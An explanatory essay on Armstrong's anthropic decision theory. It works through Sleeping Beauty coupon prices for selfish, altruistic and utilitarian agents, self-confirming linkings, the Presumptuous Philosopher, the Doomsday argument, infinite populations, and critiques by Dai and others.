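An ADT agent first finds all the decisions linked to her own. She then acts as if she controlled all of them and maximizes her expected utility, using only the non-anthropic probabilities of the possible worlds. Two decisions can match without being linked. Armstrong points out that Beauty and a stranger would both pick up a £20 note they found in the street. But if Beauty left hers, the stranger would still pick his up, whereas an identical copy of Beauty would leave hers too.

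The set of linked decisions partly fills the role of a reference class, which SSA requires someone to choose before calculating anything. A decision belongs in ADT's set if it is linked to the agent's own, so ADT doesn't have to settle separately who counts as an observer.

Armstrong starts from decisions because an anthropic probability does not determine a choice until we add a view about responsibility. Suppose two identical copies, who will always vote the same way, vote on a proposal that passes only if they are unanimous. Each could claim full responsibility for the result, since the proposal would have failed without her vote, or she could claim half. A thirder who claims half the responsibility makes the same choices as a halfer who claims all of it, even though they assign different probabilities.

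In the 2011 version he concluded that probabilities are merely tools and have no separate objective meaning. ADT does not depend on this claim. A halfer could use ADT to choose her purchases and still believe she is right about the coin.

### The three principles

Armstrong supports the theory with three principles, the first of which is consistency over time. If an agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences, the earlier self will never give up anything of value to change what the later self decides. The earlier self may make her plan depend on what she later learns, with instructions such as "if you learn that it is Monday, refuse".

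Suppose Beauty would refuse to buy a coupon for 60p on waking. On Sunday she knows that always buying at that price is profitable on average, so she would pay a few pence to anyone who could force her later self to buy. Armstrong considers this a defect because other people can profit from a predictable conflict between an agent and her later self. Consistency removes the conflict by requiring Beauty to do on waking what she would have chosen on Sunday. This is a version of the rule that she should follow the best advance plan, so a halfer who rejects that rule has the same reason to reject consistency.

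Consistency alone can't settle the incubator case, because nobody existed before the toss to make a plan. Armstrong's second principle is the irrelevance of outside details. If two situations differ only in details that the agents don't experience and that don't affect their options or preferences, the agents should decide the same way in both. He can then add an earlier person who shares the copies' preferences and plans for them, as Beauty does on Sunday.

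Armstrong concedes that some readers will find it too strong to assume that extra copies make no difference. Anthropic theories disagree about this. Under SSA, someone who knows she is in Room 1 has a different credence in heads if Room 2 contains a person instead of a rock. Anyone who lets that credence guide her bets will reject the assumption.

Selfish copies each want money for themselves, so no earlier planner can share all their preferences. For these cases, Armstrong uses a principle called the irrelevance of inside details. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two situations if both have the same possible worlds with the same probabilities, the same available choices once linked decisions are taken together, and the same value to the agents for every outcome.

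In the standard experiment, consistency over time is enough for a Beauty devoted to a cause. In the incubator, agents devoted to a cause and both kinds of utilitarian also need the principle about outside details, or the equivalent principle in Armstrong's 2011 version. In the 2011 version, only selfish agents needed the remaining principle.

### What a causal decision theorist would reject

A causal decision theorist would object to Armstrong's principle of the irrelevance of inside details because it ignores what each agent causes. Suppose that in one situation, a single person can press a button that buys two coupons, and in another, two identical copies in separate rooms can each press a button that buys one. Since the copies decide alike, both situations can end only with two coupons or none, so the principle recommends the same decision in both. But the single person causes both purchases,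 while each copy causes only one. Under causal decision theory, each copy should hold the other's choice fixed when deciding, even though they will never choose differently.

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree most sharply in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so CDT agents defect. ADT agents compare only the two results that can occur when identical agents choose alike, which are that both cooperate or both defect. They cooperate because both do better that way.

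Defenders of ADT can point out that the cooperating twins end up better off. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects this measure of rationality while criticizing a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He discusses a puzzle in which a predictor offers a person two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the predictor usually puts a million dollars in the other only if he expects her to leave the $1,000. Whatever she sees in the boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Yet most people who leave the $1,000 get the million, because the predictor expected them to leave it. Schwarz maintains that taking both boxes is rational even though the people who take only one become rich.

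For the coupon, this dispute is mostly about how to justify the price. A thirder who follows CDT and adds up the money from both awakenings pays 67p, the same as an ADT agent with those preferences. The dispute affects what Beauty does when the value of one choice depends on her other choices. In Conitzer's game without a coin, a CDT agent presses Right at all three awakenings and earns half of what she would have earned by pressing Left. An ADT agent treats the three presses as one decision and presses Left.

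Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to get the same results without giving up CDT. They look for self-locating beliefs that would lead a causal decision theorist to the best advance plan, such as the belief that she might be in a simulation run by the predictor. Their approach relies on the kind of anthropic belief that Armstrong wants to do without.

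### Prices for agents who care about more than themselves

In *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011), Armstrong's slogan for an agent devoted to a cause is "Save the rainforests". She doesn't care about her own welfare and may not care about anyone's. Her cause need not be good, and Armstrong's examples include drowning kittens. A pound helps the cause equally whichever copy earned it, so two purchases after tails are worth 2(1 − *x*), as in the best advance plan. Her expected gain is therefore 1 − 3*x*/2, so she pays up to 67p.

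This result assumes that gains from the two awakenings add up. Armstrong describes a Beauty who receives her winnings as textbooks instead of money. She reads them immediately and uses the knowledge for her cause a week after the experiment. If the coin landed tails, the drug has erased what she learned on Monday, so she benefits from only one of her two purchases. Her expected gain is ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, so she pays at most 50p, although her aims are the same.

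A total utilitarian wants to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. After tails, two copies each gain 1 − *x*, so she makes the same calculation as the agent devoted to a cause and also pays up to 67p. She doesn't have to care about strangers. She might refuse to share a chocolate bar with Snow White, as long as she doesn't mind which copy of Beauty eats it. If she does care about strangers, the price stays the same because the coupons don't affect their welfare.

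An average utilitarian wants welfare per person to be as high as possible. If she counts only the copies, the two gains after tails are divided between two people, so the average gain is [(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)]/2 = 1 − *x*. Her expected gain is therefore ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and she pays up to 50p.

### Two ways of being selfish

For selfish agents, the price depends on what they mean by "me". Armstrong's 2011 version had only one kind of selfish agent, who pays 50p. In the revised version, he distinguishes a "physically" selfish agent, who cares about the person with her body, from a "psychologically" selfish one, who identifies herself by her mind.

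The distinction matters in the incubator because there are two possible bodies, A and B, and the machine creates only one of them after heads. Suppose that each is equally likely. There are then three possible worlds:

| World | Non-anthropic probability | Physically selfish agent with body A | Psychologically selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only A exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only B exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
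| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

If only B exists, the physically selfish agent with body A isn't there to buy a coupon, and she doesn't care what happens to B's money. Her expected gain is

¼(−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4

so she pays up to 67p. The psychologically selfish agent counts herself as present whichever body the machine creates after heads. Her expected gain is

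¼(−*x*) + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

so she pays up to 50p. After tails, another copy has a mind just like hers, but she cares only about her own experiences and counts only one gain.

The physically selfish agent's calculation implicitly contains the thirder's credence. When she finds herself awake, she could rule out the world in which only B exists. The other two worlds have probabilities 1/4 and 1/2, which become 1/3 and 2/3 when rescaled to sum to 1. But she gains and loses nothing in the B-only world, so she pays the same price whether she updates or not.

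In the standard experiment, Beauty has the same body on Monday and Tuesday. If she cares about that body's whole future, she adds the gains from both days and again pays 67p. Armstrong gets a selfish Beauty who pays 50p in this experiment by imagining a hedonist who cares so little about the future that the Monday and Tuesday Beauties are effectively indifferent to each other.

In 2011, Armstrong argued for the selfish price of 50p by comparing selfish copies with average utilitarian copies. Both cases have the same possible worlds, probabilities and choices. If the copies buy at price *x*, each copy of either kind values the result at −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails. The values after tails match because selfish copies count only their own winnings, while average utilitarians add up both copies' winnings and divide by two. Under the principle about inside details, both kinds should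 therefore pay the same price.

Armstrong also reaches this price through a case he calls Sleeping Anti-Beauty, in which the two copies after tails hate each other, perhaps because somebody will later make them fight to the death. If each copy's gain is the other's loss, two purchases after tails cancel out. Buying then has an expected gain of ½(−*x*) + ½ × 0 = −*x*/2, so she won't pay anything for a coupon. Armstrong suggests treating a selfish agent as an equal mixture of this one and the agent devoted to a cause, since indifference to a copy lies halfway between opposing her aims and sharing them. The average of their expected gains is ½(1 − 3*x*/2) + ½(−*x*/2) = ½ − *x*, which gives a price of 50p.

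The selfish cases take ADT beyond UDT, the theory it came from. Dai's formula assigns a value to complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't indicate which of two identical people is "me". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that indexical values, which refer to "me", "here" or "now", are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them won't endorse them on reflection. He puts "solves" in quotation marks when describing how UDT deals with this problem. Armstrong's selfish prices therefore have less support from UDT than his other prices do, and depend more on his principle about inside details.

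| Agent | Expected gain from always buying at price *x* | Highest price | Credence in tails it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted to a cause | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 (SIA) |
| Total utilitarian | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 (SIA) |
| Average utilitarian among copies | ½ − *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 (SSA) |
| Physically selfish, incubator | ½ − 3*x*/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 (SIA) |
| Psychologically selfish | ½ − *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 (SSA) |

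These agents agree on the coin's odds but disagree about the price. Armstrong thinks this explains some of the conflicting intuitions about Sleeping Beauty, because people imagine her with different preferences without saying so. He uses the same division to analyse the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is almost certain of whichever physical theory implies more observers, and the Doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will die out early. One possible objection is that this approach now attributes to values everything that was once attributed to probabilities.

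### An average that includes other people

Most average utilitarians would care about more people than Beauty's copies. Suppose that *N* other people exist whichever way the coin lands, and that the coupon doesn't affect them. After heads, there are 1 + *N* people, and buying changes average welfare by −*x*/(1 + *N*). After tails, there are 2 + *N* people, and buying changes it by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *N*). Each result has probability 1/2, so at the highest acceptable price

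*x*/(1 + *N*) = 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *N*)

and therefore

*x* = (2 + 2*N*)/(4 + 3*N*).

With no other people, the price is 50p. It rises to about 57p with one other person, 60p with two and about 65p with ten. As *N* grows, the price approaches 2/3 of a pound, or about 67p, because the population is then nearly the same size whether the coin creates one copy or two. Dividing by the population therefore makes almost no difference, and the average utilitarian acts like a total utilitarian. In a world with billions of people, she would pay a tiny fraction of a penny less than 2/3 of a pound.

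SSA has the same dependence on outsiders. Suppose that a halfer includes the *N* other people in her reference class and then learns that she is one of the people the incubator created. If the coin landed heads, she had 1 chance in 1 + *N* of being one of them. If it landed tails, she had 2 chances in 2 + *N*. Her credence in tails is therefore

[2/(2 + *N*)] ÷ [1/(1 + *N*) + 2/(2 + *N*)] = (2 + 2*N*)/(4 + 3*N*)

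which is identical to the price above. As she enlarges her reference class, she moves from the halfer's answer to the thirder's.

Under SSA, she has to decide whether the strangers belong in her reference class, and no fact about the strangers settles that. An average utilitarian has to decide whether she cares about their welfare. That can also be hard to decide, but she has to do it anyway to make ordinary moral decisions. The formula also shows how unusual the agent who pays 50p is, since she cares about the average among her copies and gives no weight to anybody else.

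### Agents who are not identical

Decisions are easiest to link when the agents are exact copies, because two computers that run the same deterministic program on the same input return the same output. Even a small difference can break the link when an agent tries to use it. Armstrong's 2011 version describes two programs that are identical except that the first has an instruction to assume that both will make the same decision. They might do so if neither used this assumption. But once the first program acts on it, that program may choose differently from the second, which makes the assumption false.

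Agents can therefore rely on a link only if it remains true when they all act on it. Armstrong calls such a link a self-confirming linking. To test a link, an agent supposes that everyone accepts it, works out what each would then choose, and checks whether those choices are consistent with the link.

In his 2011 example, two agents who exist after tails are devoted to the same cause, but one of them dislikes trading enough that buying a coupon costs her the equivalent of 5p. Suppose the coupon costs 60p. If the agents treat their decisions as separate, the one who doesn't mind trading expects ½(−0.60) + ½(0.40) = −0.10 and the other expects −0.15, so they both refuse. If they treat their decisions as linked, the first expects ½(−0.60) + ½ × 2(0.40) = 0.10 and the other expects 0.05, so they both buy, and their decisions are in fact linked as they assumed.

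At 66p, the agents can't consistently assume that their decisions are linked. If they do, the agent who doesn't mind trading expects to gain 1p and would buy, but the other expects to lose 4p and would refuse, which contradicts the assumption. They go back to treating their decisions as separate, and both refuse. Above 67p, both refuse even if they assume their decisions are linked.

In the 2017 version, some agents value the coupon 5p more than others do. At prices below 67p, they all want to buy if they can count on the others to do the same. Between 67p and about 72p, only those who value it more do. The rule "we all make the same decision" then holds only if the agents happen to value the coupon equally, so Armstrong calls it self-confirming with a certain probability. Agents with different valuations will prefer different linkings. Armstrong also leaves open whether they should choose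 a linking before or after each learns how much she values the coupon.

Several linkings can be self-confirming in the same situation. One comes from causal decision theory, where agents treat their choices as independent and act accordingly. Armstrong observes that another linking is often better for everyone. But sometimes no single linking is best for all the agents, and they would have to bargain over which one to use, a problem he sets aside. In a comment on his 2017 announcement, a contributor to UDT placed bargaining and blackmail on the last and least understood of four levels of open problems in the theory. Armstrong replied that he doubted there was much clean theory to find there.

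A link can be hard to recognise even when there is nothing to bargain over. Dai's 2009 proposal relies on a "mathematical intuition" that estimates how one program's output bears on another's, and he called reasoning under such uncertainty an open problem. His 2023 post adds that people can't represent their own decisions as well-defined mathematical problems, so it is unclear how they should reason about such links. Armstrong suggested in 2011 that an agent could use the probability of a link when she can't prove one, but he left the details for later. These difficulties don't affect his coupon prices because Beauty knows her other self is in an identical situation.

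### What Armstrong claims is required

Armstrong's strongest claim is a conditional, normative one about identical agents. If they accept the principles and have the preferences he describes, they should pay the prices he derives. Someone who thinks the causal effects of her choice matter in themselves can reject the principle about inside details, and the coupon calculations don't show that she is wrong.

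The principles do not establish all of ADT. Armstrong noted in 2011 that they require agents to have exactly the same preferences, whereas ADT needs only linked decisions. He therefore defends self-confirming linkings between different agents on practical grounds, because agents who can use them often get results they all prefer, and does not claim that rationality requires using them.

The 60p coupon in the trading example supports the practical claim. Two agents who treat their decisions as separate refuse it and gain nothing, while two who link their decisions expect to gain, even though one of them dislikes trading. Someone designing these agents, or choosing in advance which kind to become, would have good reason to prefer the kind that links its decisions. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that buying the coupon is rational for an agent already in the room.

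## Does the puzzle disappear, or does it return as a question about values?

The coupon is a small test of anthropic decision theory (ADT). Armstrong also applies the theory to two larger puzzles, in which people seem to learn about the size of the universe or the survival of humanity just by considering who they are. He claims that ADT removes the strangeness of these conclusions. But his answers depend on what each person cares about, so critics have asked whether he solved the puzzles or only turned them into questions about values.

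### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA), the thirder's rule. In the thought experiment, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. Nothing else the physicists know favours either theory, so they plan a simple experiment to rule one out. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because he can already show that T2 is about a trillion times more likely. According to the mathematician Haggstrom (2022), this case is a large part of why Bostrom came to favour the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the halfer's rule.

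The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. Both theories start with probability 1/2, and there are a trillion times as many observers he might be if T2 is true, so his odds on T2 are a trillion to one. Even if an experiment favoured T1 by a million to one, he would still consider T2 a million times more likely. Under SSA, extra observers are not evidence for a theory, so the odds stay even until the physicists have their result.

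In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe has only a trillion observers, which makes the larger one a trillion trillion times as populous. He points out that the extra observers matter only if the philosopher might be one of them. If each universe contained one presumptuous philosopher, SIA would favour neither. Armstrong therefore puts one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger, and assumes that they all reason alike. This setup has the same structure as the incubator problem, but with a trillion trillion people instead of two.

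Suppose that each philosopher may pay £*x* for a coupon worth £1 if the universe is the larger one, and let *N* be a trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher counts only his own coupon, so his expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*. He pays up to 50p, which is a bet at even odds. A total utilitarian counts everyone's coupons, so his expected gain is ½ × *N*(1 − *x*) − ½*x*. He pays up to £*N*/(*N* + 1), which is a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

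Armstrong finds neither bet paradoxical. The selfish philosopher isn't presumptuous, and the altruistic one doesn't need to claim any knowledge of physics to bet on the larger universe. He bets on it because, if it is real, a trillion trillion others win along with him. Armstrong also suggests that people may accept 1/3 for Beauty but find the philosopher ridiculous because they picture Beauty as caring about all her awakenings and the philosopher as caring only about himself.

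Of Armstrong's two kinds of selfish agent, though, only the psychologically selfish one bets at even odds. A physically selfish philosopher gains and loses nothing in a universe where his body doesn't exist. Suppose there are *N* possible bodies, and the smaller universe contains just one of them, each with equal probability. His expected gain is then

½ × (1/*N*)(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*)

so he pays up to *N*/(*N* + 1), the same as the total utilitarian. He makes the presumptuous bet without any altruism to explain it. His outlook isn't exotic, either, since many selfish people would say that a world in which they were never born is of no concern to them. Armstrong's own summary gives physically selfish agents the thirder's odds, but his discussion of the philosopher mentions only selfishness in general. He does remark in a footnote that selfishness is not a stable concept.

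The altruist's behaviour also remains as extreme as before. He would still bet on the larger universe despite strong experimental evidence for the smaller one. Armstrong replies that this is no stranger than any other case of maximizing expected utility when a tiny probability comes with an enormous payoff. The comparison is fair, but many people find those cases strange too.

According to the post *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard*, much of the strangeness in puzzles like this one comes from the prior, the probabilities people assign before any anthropic reasoning. If Bostrom's physicists had first considered T2 a trillion times less likely than T1, SIA would have made the odds even. ADT uses the same starting probabilities, so a total utilitarian would also have bet at even odds.

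### A dollar against a death

In a 2009 post, Dai supposed that the physicists' experiment costs one dollar to run. If they skip it and assume T2, they will later build a power plant based on that theory. If T1 is true, the plant will blow up and kill someone.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), T1 and T2 keep their initial probabilities of 1/2, but the agent's decision procedure runs about a trillion times as often if T2 is true. Skipping the experiment would save a trillion people a dollar each under T2 for every person it would kill under T1. If the agent adds up these effects, she should skip the experiment unless one death is worse than the loss of about a trillion dollars.

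Dai compares this choice to a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Someone who thinks no number of specks can outweigh the torture may also think no number of saved dollars can outweigh a death. She will then run the experiment, as a person who rejects SIA would. Someone who adds up small benefits across people will skip it, as a person who accepts SIA would. Yet both can agree that, seen from outside, the two theories are equally likely.

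### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument seems to show that humanity will probably die out soon. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom presents it by supposing that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 60 billion people were born before you. He assumes for the sake of argument that humans are the only intelligent life in the cosmos.

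Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random person among everyone who will ever live. The probability of having your exact birth rank is then 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so your birth rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. If you had given the smaller total a probability of only 5%, that probability rises to 50/(50 + 0.95), or about 98%.

Under SIA this shift disappears, because there are 1,000 times as many people you might have been if the total is large, which exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank. ADT gives decisions instead of probabilities, so it does not imply that selfish and altruistic people should disagree about the probability of extinction, though it might seem to. Armstrong therefore looks for a decision that a fear of doom would affect.

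He imagines an average utilitarian who must choose between two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, and X guarantees humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if event Y happens, and Y has nothing to do with survival. Both events have probability *p*. There will be Ω humans in total if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it doesn't. A pound raises average welfare by 1/Ω in the larger population and 1/ω in the smaller one, so the values of the coupons are

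X coupon: *p*/Ω

Y coupon: *p*[*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω]

Take *p* = 1/2, with a total population of 10 if humanity survives and 1 if it doesn't. There are four equally likely cases.

| Case | Population | Value from X coupon | Value from Y coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X only | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Y only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.275 |

She values the Y coupon 5.5 times as highly as the X coupon, although the events are equally likely. With Bostrom's populations, she would value it about 500 times as highly. She gives survival a probability of exactly 1/2, and prefers the Y coupon because it can pay out in a small population, where a pound raises the average more. Armstrong calls this a quirk of average utilitarianism. An observer might mistake her preference for a belief that humanity will die out.

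Her choice matches the Doomsday argument exactly. A believer in SSA who learned that she was the first human would lower her credence in survival from 1/2 to 1/11 but keep her credence in Y at 1/2. If this believer cared only about the money, she too would value the Y coupon 5.5 times as highly as the survival coupon.

Other people have no such preference. A total utilitarian values each coupon at 50p because a pound does the same good in a population of any size. A selfish person who is already alive also values each at 50p, because she collects her pound whether or not future generations exist. An average utilitarian would also be indifferent if everyone who ever lived received a coupon, because either payout would then raise average welfare by £1, whatever the population size. The effect depends on one person deciding early in history, just as the Doomsday argument depends on knowing your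 birth rank.

It also depends on who else exists. If the universe contains a vast number of aliens whose welfare she includes in the average, human extinction hardly changes the total population, and the coupons are worth nearly the same to her. The original argument likewise depends on Bostrom's assumption that humans are alone. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the non-anthropic probabilities imply. His calculation supports this as advice about what to do, but a convinced halfer could accept the advice and still expect doom.

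### Infinite populations

SSA has no clear meaning if a world contains infinitely many observers, because they can't all have the same probability of being picked. SIA fails in more cases. Armstrong notes that it breaks down whenever the expected number of observers is infinite, which can happen even if the actual number is certain to be finite.

A reader of Armstrong's work gave a short proof in the discussion *If we are using Solomonoff induction, won't the expected population be infinite?*. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could work through, with more for simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that the population is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected population (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8), so the total is infinite. Because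 this hypothesis has some probability, the overall expected population is infinite too. SIA then gives each of these population sizes the same weight, but infinitely many equal weights cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, and for any size you name, you are almost certainly in a larger world.

Armstrong says that ADT still works with infinitely many observers if the agent has only finitely many options or if her utilities are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. But a total utilitarian's utilities are not bounded, because she counts each person's welfare equally and the value of a world therefore grows with its population. The infinite sum that appeared in SIA's probabilities then appears in her expected utilities. Armstrong replied that he was tempted to require bounded utilities for this reason.

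The same reader described two ways to set a bound. An agent could ignore all worlds above some enormous size and let value grow with population up to that limit. Worlds just below the limit would then dominate her decisions, much as they would under SIA. Or she could care a great deal about her family, less about other people on Earth, and hardly at all about distant aliens. A universe full of aliens would then be worth little more to her than one containing only our planet and its surroundings. Suppose a coupon costs one cent and pays a million dollars if Earth is the only inhabited planet. The second agent would gladly buy it if she thought the chance that we are alone was above 1 in 100 million. The first would turn it down, because its price matters far more in the crowded worlds. ADT gives the two agents opposite answers entirely because they limit their concern in different ways.

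### Giving up anthropic probabilities

Some writers conclude that we should stop using anthropic probabilities. A February 2015 update to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* retracts most of the original essay's reasoning. It recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once and comparing hypotheses only by their non-anthropic probabilities. This identifies who is making the decision, but it doesn't settle whether two copies who each enjoy a chocolate bar are twice as good as one, and the price of the coupon depends on that.

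The researcher Tristan Cook also argues for reasoning with decisions alone, and considers ADT the right way to do it. If he had to choose a traditional theory, he would rank them by how well they lead to the best advance plan. He puts SSA with a "minimal" reference class first, meaning a class that contains only observers in exactly your situation. It must be paired with a decision theory in which you choose for all your copies. SIA comes second, and must be paired with a decision theory in which you choose only for yourself. SSA with a wider reference class comes last because no standard decision theory can make it follow the best plan.

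Changing the coupon offer shows the problem with a wider reference class. Suppose that after tails, the researchers choose one of the two awakenings at random and offer Beauty a coupon only then. She will get one offer however the coin lands, so on Sunday she would plan to pay up to 50p. A halfer who counts all awakenings in her reference class reasons that an offer was certain after heads but had only a 1/2 chance of coming at a given awakening after tails. Her credence in tails falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so she will pay only up to 33p. Switching between CDT and EDT can't correct this, because there is no second purchase for them to treat differently. A halfer who counts only awakenings with an offer keeps her credence at 1/2 and will pay up to 50p. A thirder will also pay up to 50p, because her credence in tails falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

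To work, Cook's favourite combination requires Beauty to count only the choices she makes at awakenings just like her present one. If she also counts similar choices at awakenings that look different, as an evidential decision theorist might, she loses money in Conitzer's coloured-rooms case. Cook chooses between theories of belief according to which decision theory he prefers. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that only the decisions matter, but a philosopher who wants to know whether the coin landed heads will find it backwards.

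### One price, many explanations

Dai's 2009 post summarizes the situation in one sentence: "Updateless Decision Theory converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems." The coupon shows how complete this conversion is. Suppose the coin is fair, every awakening is alike and Beauty can buy a coupon at each. The most she will pay depends on three numbers:

- *c*, her credence in tails divided by her credence in heads
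- *m*, the number of coupons she counts after tails for each one she counts after heads
- *v*, how much she cares about the gain or loss on each coupon after tails, compared with one after heads

Multiply them to get *k* = *c* × *m* × *v*. At price *x*, she weighs a gain of 1 − *x* after tails *k* times as heavily as a loss of *x* after heads. She buys if *k*(1 − *x*) is greater than *x*, so her highest price is

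*k*/(1 + *k*).

| Beauty's reasoning | *c* | *m* | *v* | *k* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer, counts only this coupon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50p |
| Halfer, counts both and averages them | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 50p |
| Halfer, counts both and adds them | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67p |
| Thirder, counts only this coupon | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67p |
| Thirder, counts both and averages them | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 67p |
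| Thirder, counts both and adds them | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 80p |

If Beauty pays up to 67p, we learn that *k* is 2, but not which of the three numbers makes it 2. She may consider tails twice as likely as heads, count two purchases, or care twice as much about what happens after tails. Offering her a different bet doesn't help. The most she would pay for a coupon that pays out on heads is 1/(1 + *k*), which depends on the same *k*.

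Varying the experiment doesn't separate her beliefs from her values unless we already know something about those values. The halfer who pays 33p when the offer comes only once has *c* = 1/2 and *v* = 1. A thirder who cares half as much about money won after tails has *c* = 1 and *v* = 1/2 in that experiment, and also pays 33p. Ordinary bets also mix belief with value, but the number of people making them doesn't usually depend on the result.

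An ADT agent always sets *c* to the coin's non-anthropic odds, so any difference between two such agents' prices must come from *m* or *v*. A thirder who follows CDT attributes the same 67p to *c*. The thirder and the ADT agent behave identically, which is why Dai could describe a disagreement about the Presumptuous Philosopher as a disagreement about ethics.

Dai saw three ways to respond. People who are more confident about probability than about morality can adjust their morality to match. For example, someone certain that the philosopher is wrong might stop adding up small benefits across enormous numbers of people. People who are more confident about morality can adjust their probabilities instead. The third response is to reject the whole approach because what we believe shouldn't depend so closely on what we value. Dai admitted that he had gone back and forth between the first two.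 He once argued for weighting individuals differently according to a measure of complexity, and at another time suggested that the choice of prior might be more or less arbitrary.

A reader told Dai that he cared only about the world he was in, so he would pay for the experiment. Dai answered with Counterfactual Mugging, which rewards only agents who would have paid after the other coin result. Anyone who expects such offers has a reason to want her future self to care about coin results that didn't happen. So how much to care about worlds that turn out not to exist is also a question about values.

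### Has the problem only moved?

Armstrong extended the method from probabilities to anticipation in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*. People who expect to be copied or lose their memories wonder which future person they should expect to be. Armstrong proposes asking how many chocolate bars a future person would have to receive for you to give up one now. If you were one of two identical copies and one of you was about to die, you might gladly give up a bar so that the survivor could have two. You probably wouldn't do so for a stranger. He says that this locates the problem in the utility function but doesn't immediately solve it, whereas he thinks the method does immediately solve Sleeping Beauty.

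One commenter complained that UDT "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". Most people think of their utility in terms of what happens to them, but UDT requires preferences about the whole universe, including whether it is better or worse for an extra copy of you to exist and eat a slightly inferior piece of chocolate. The commenter thought that such preferences combine probability and utility into a single object that is easier to calculate with but much harder to discover by introspection. Dai replied that he had openly described converting the problem into one of ethics.

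The commenter also thought that some anthropic questions must have definite answers, because people who go through repeated copying will observe certain results more often than others. Dai responded with a thought experiment. In each round, a subject labelled A is joined by two new copies, B and C. Before learning their labels, all three guess "A" or "not A". The experimenters then reveal the labels and make another copy of each person who guessed correctly, and that copy eats a cake. At the end of the round, they delete everybody except the original A, who goes on to the next round. (Dai has the cakes go to extra copies so that A doesn't get sick of them.)

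The survivor remembers being A every time, yet guessing "not A" yields two cakes per round and guessing "A" only one. The commenter objected that deleting people to change the frequencies was cheating, and that if we count everyone who hears a label, a third are A. That is a sensible way to count, but as with Beauty's awakenings, we must first decide whose observations to include.

Another critic gave Armstrong two problems. In both, one person exists after heads and two after tails, and heads and tails each have a non-anthropic probability of 1/2. In the first problem, you have a 1/3 chance of being each of the three possible people. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person after heads and a 1/4 chance of being each person after tails. Someone who only wants a candy bar for herself would pay up to 2/3 of a bar for a bet on tails in the first problem and up to 1/2 in the second.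 But an ADT agent uses only the non-anthropic probabilities, which are the same in both. She pays 1/2 in both problems if she averages the winnings after tails, and 2/3 in both if she adds them. The critic concluded that no preference in ADT corresponds to ordinary selfishness.

Armstrong replied that the critic had not fully specified the problems, because he had stated anthropic probabilities without the theory that produced them. Given the coin's odds and what each agent wants, ADT produces a definite price and leaves nothing to adjust afterwards. He also denied that "selfish" and "altruistic" were corrections made to get the desired answer, since a person is altruistic only if she really wants others to be happy.

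This is a good defence for agents who care about something besides themselves. A total utilitarian had her values before she heard of Sleeping Beauty, and she needs them for other decisions. She can use them to decide to pay 67p without a separate opinion about the anthropic probability.

The defence is weaker for selfish agents. The critic pointed out that somebody has to translate "I want this for myself" into a value for each possible world before applying ADT, and that this translation is a piece of anthropic reasoning. Armstrong's two selfish agents support this point. They disagree only about whether a person created after heads with a different body would have been them, yet that changes the philosopher's odds from even to a trillion trillion to one. Few selfish people have an opinion about this before they meet such a puzzle. If they form one because it leads to a betting price that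 seems right, they cannot then use their values to justify that price.

### Whether selfish values survive reflection

Dai himself had doubts by 2023. In his post on UDT's open problems, he wrote that treating theories of anthropic reasoning as preferences seems to sidestep the question, and he asked, "where are these preferences supposed to come from?" He told a commenter that he knew of no good reason to think the approach was wrong, but he would not call the problem solved until somebody showed which preferences are right, or that no fact settles it. He also worried that turning the problem into one about preferences could make it harder, because people have a poor record of solving ethical problems.

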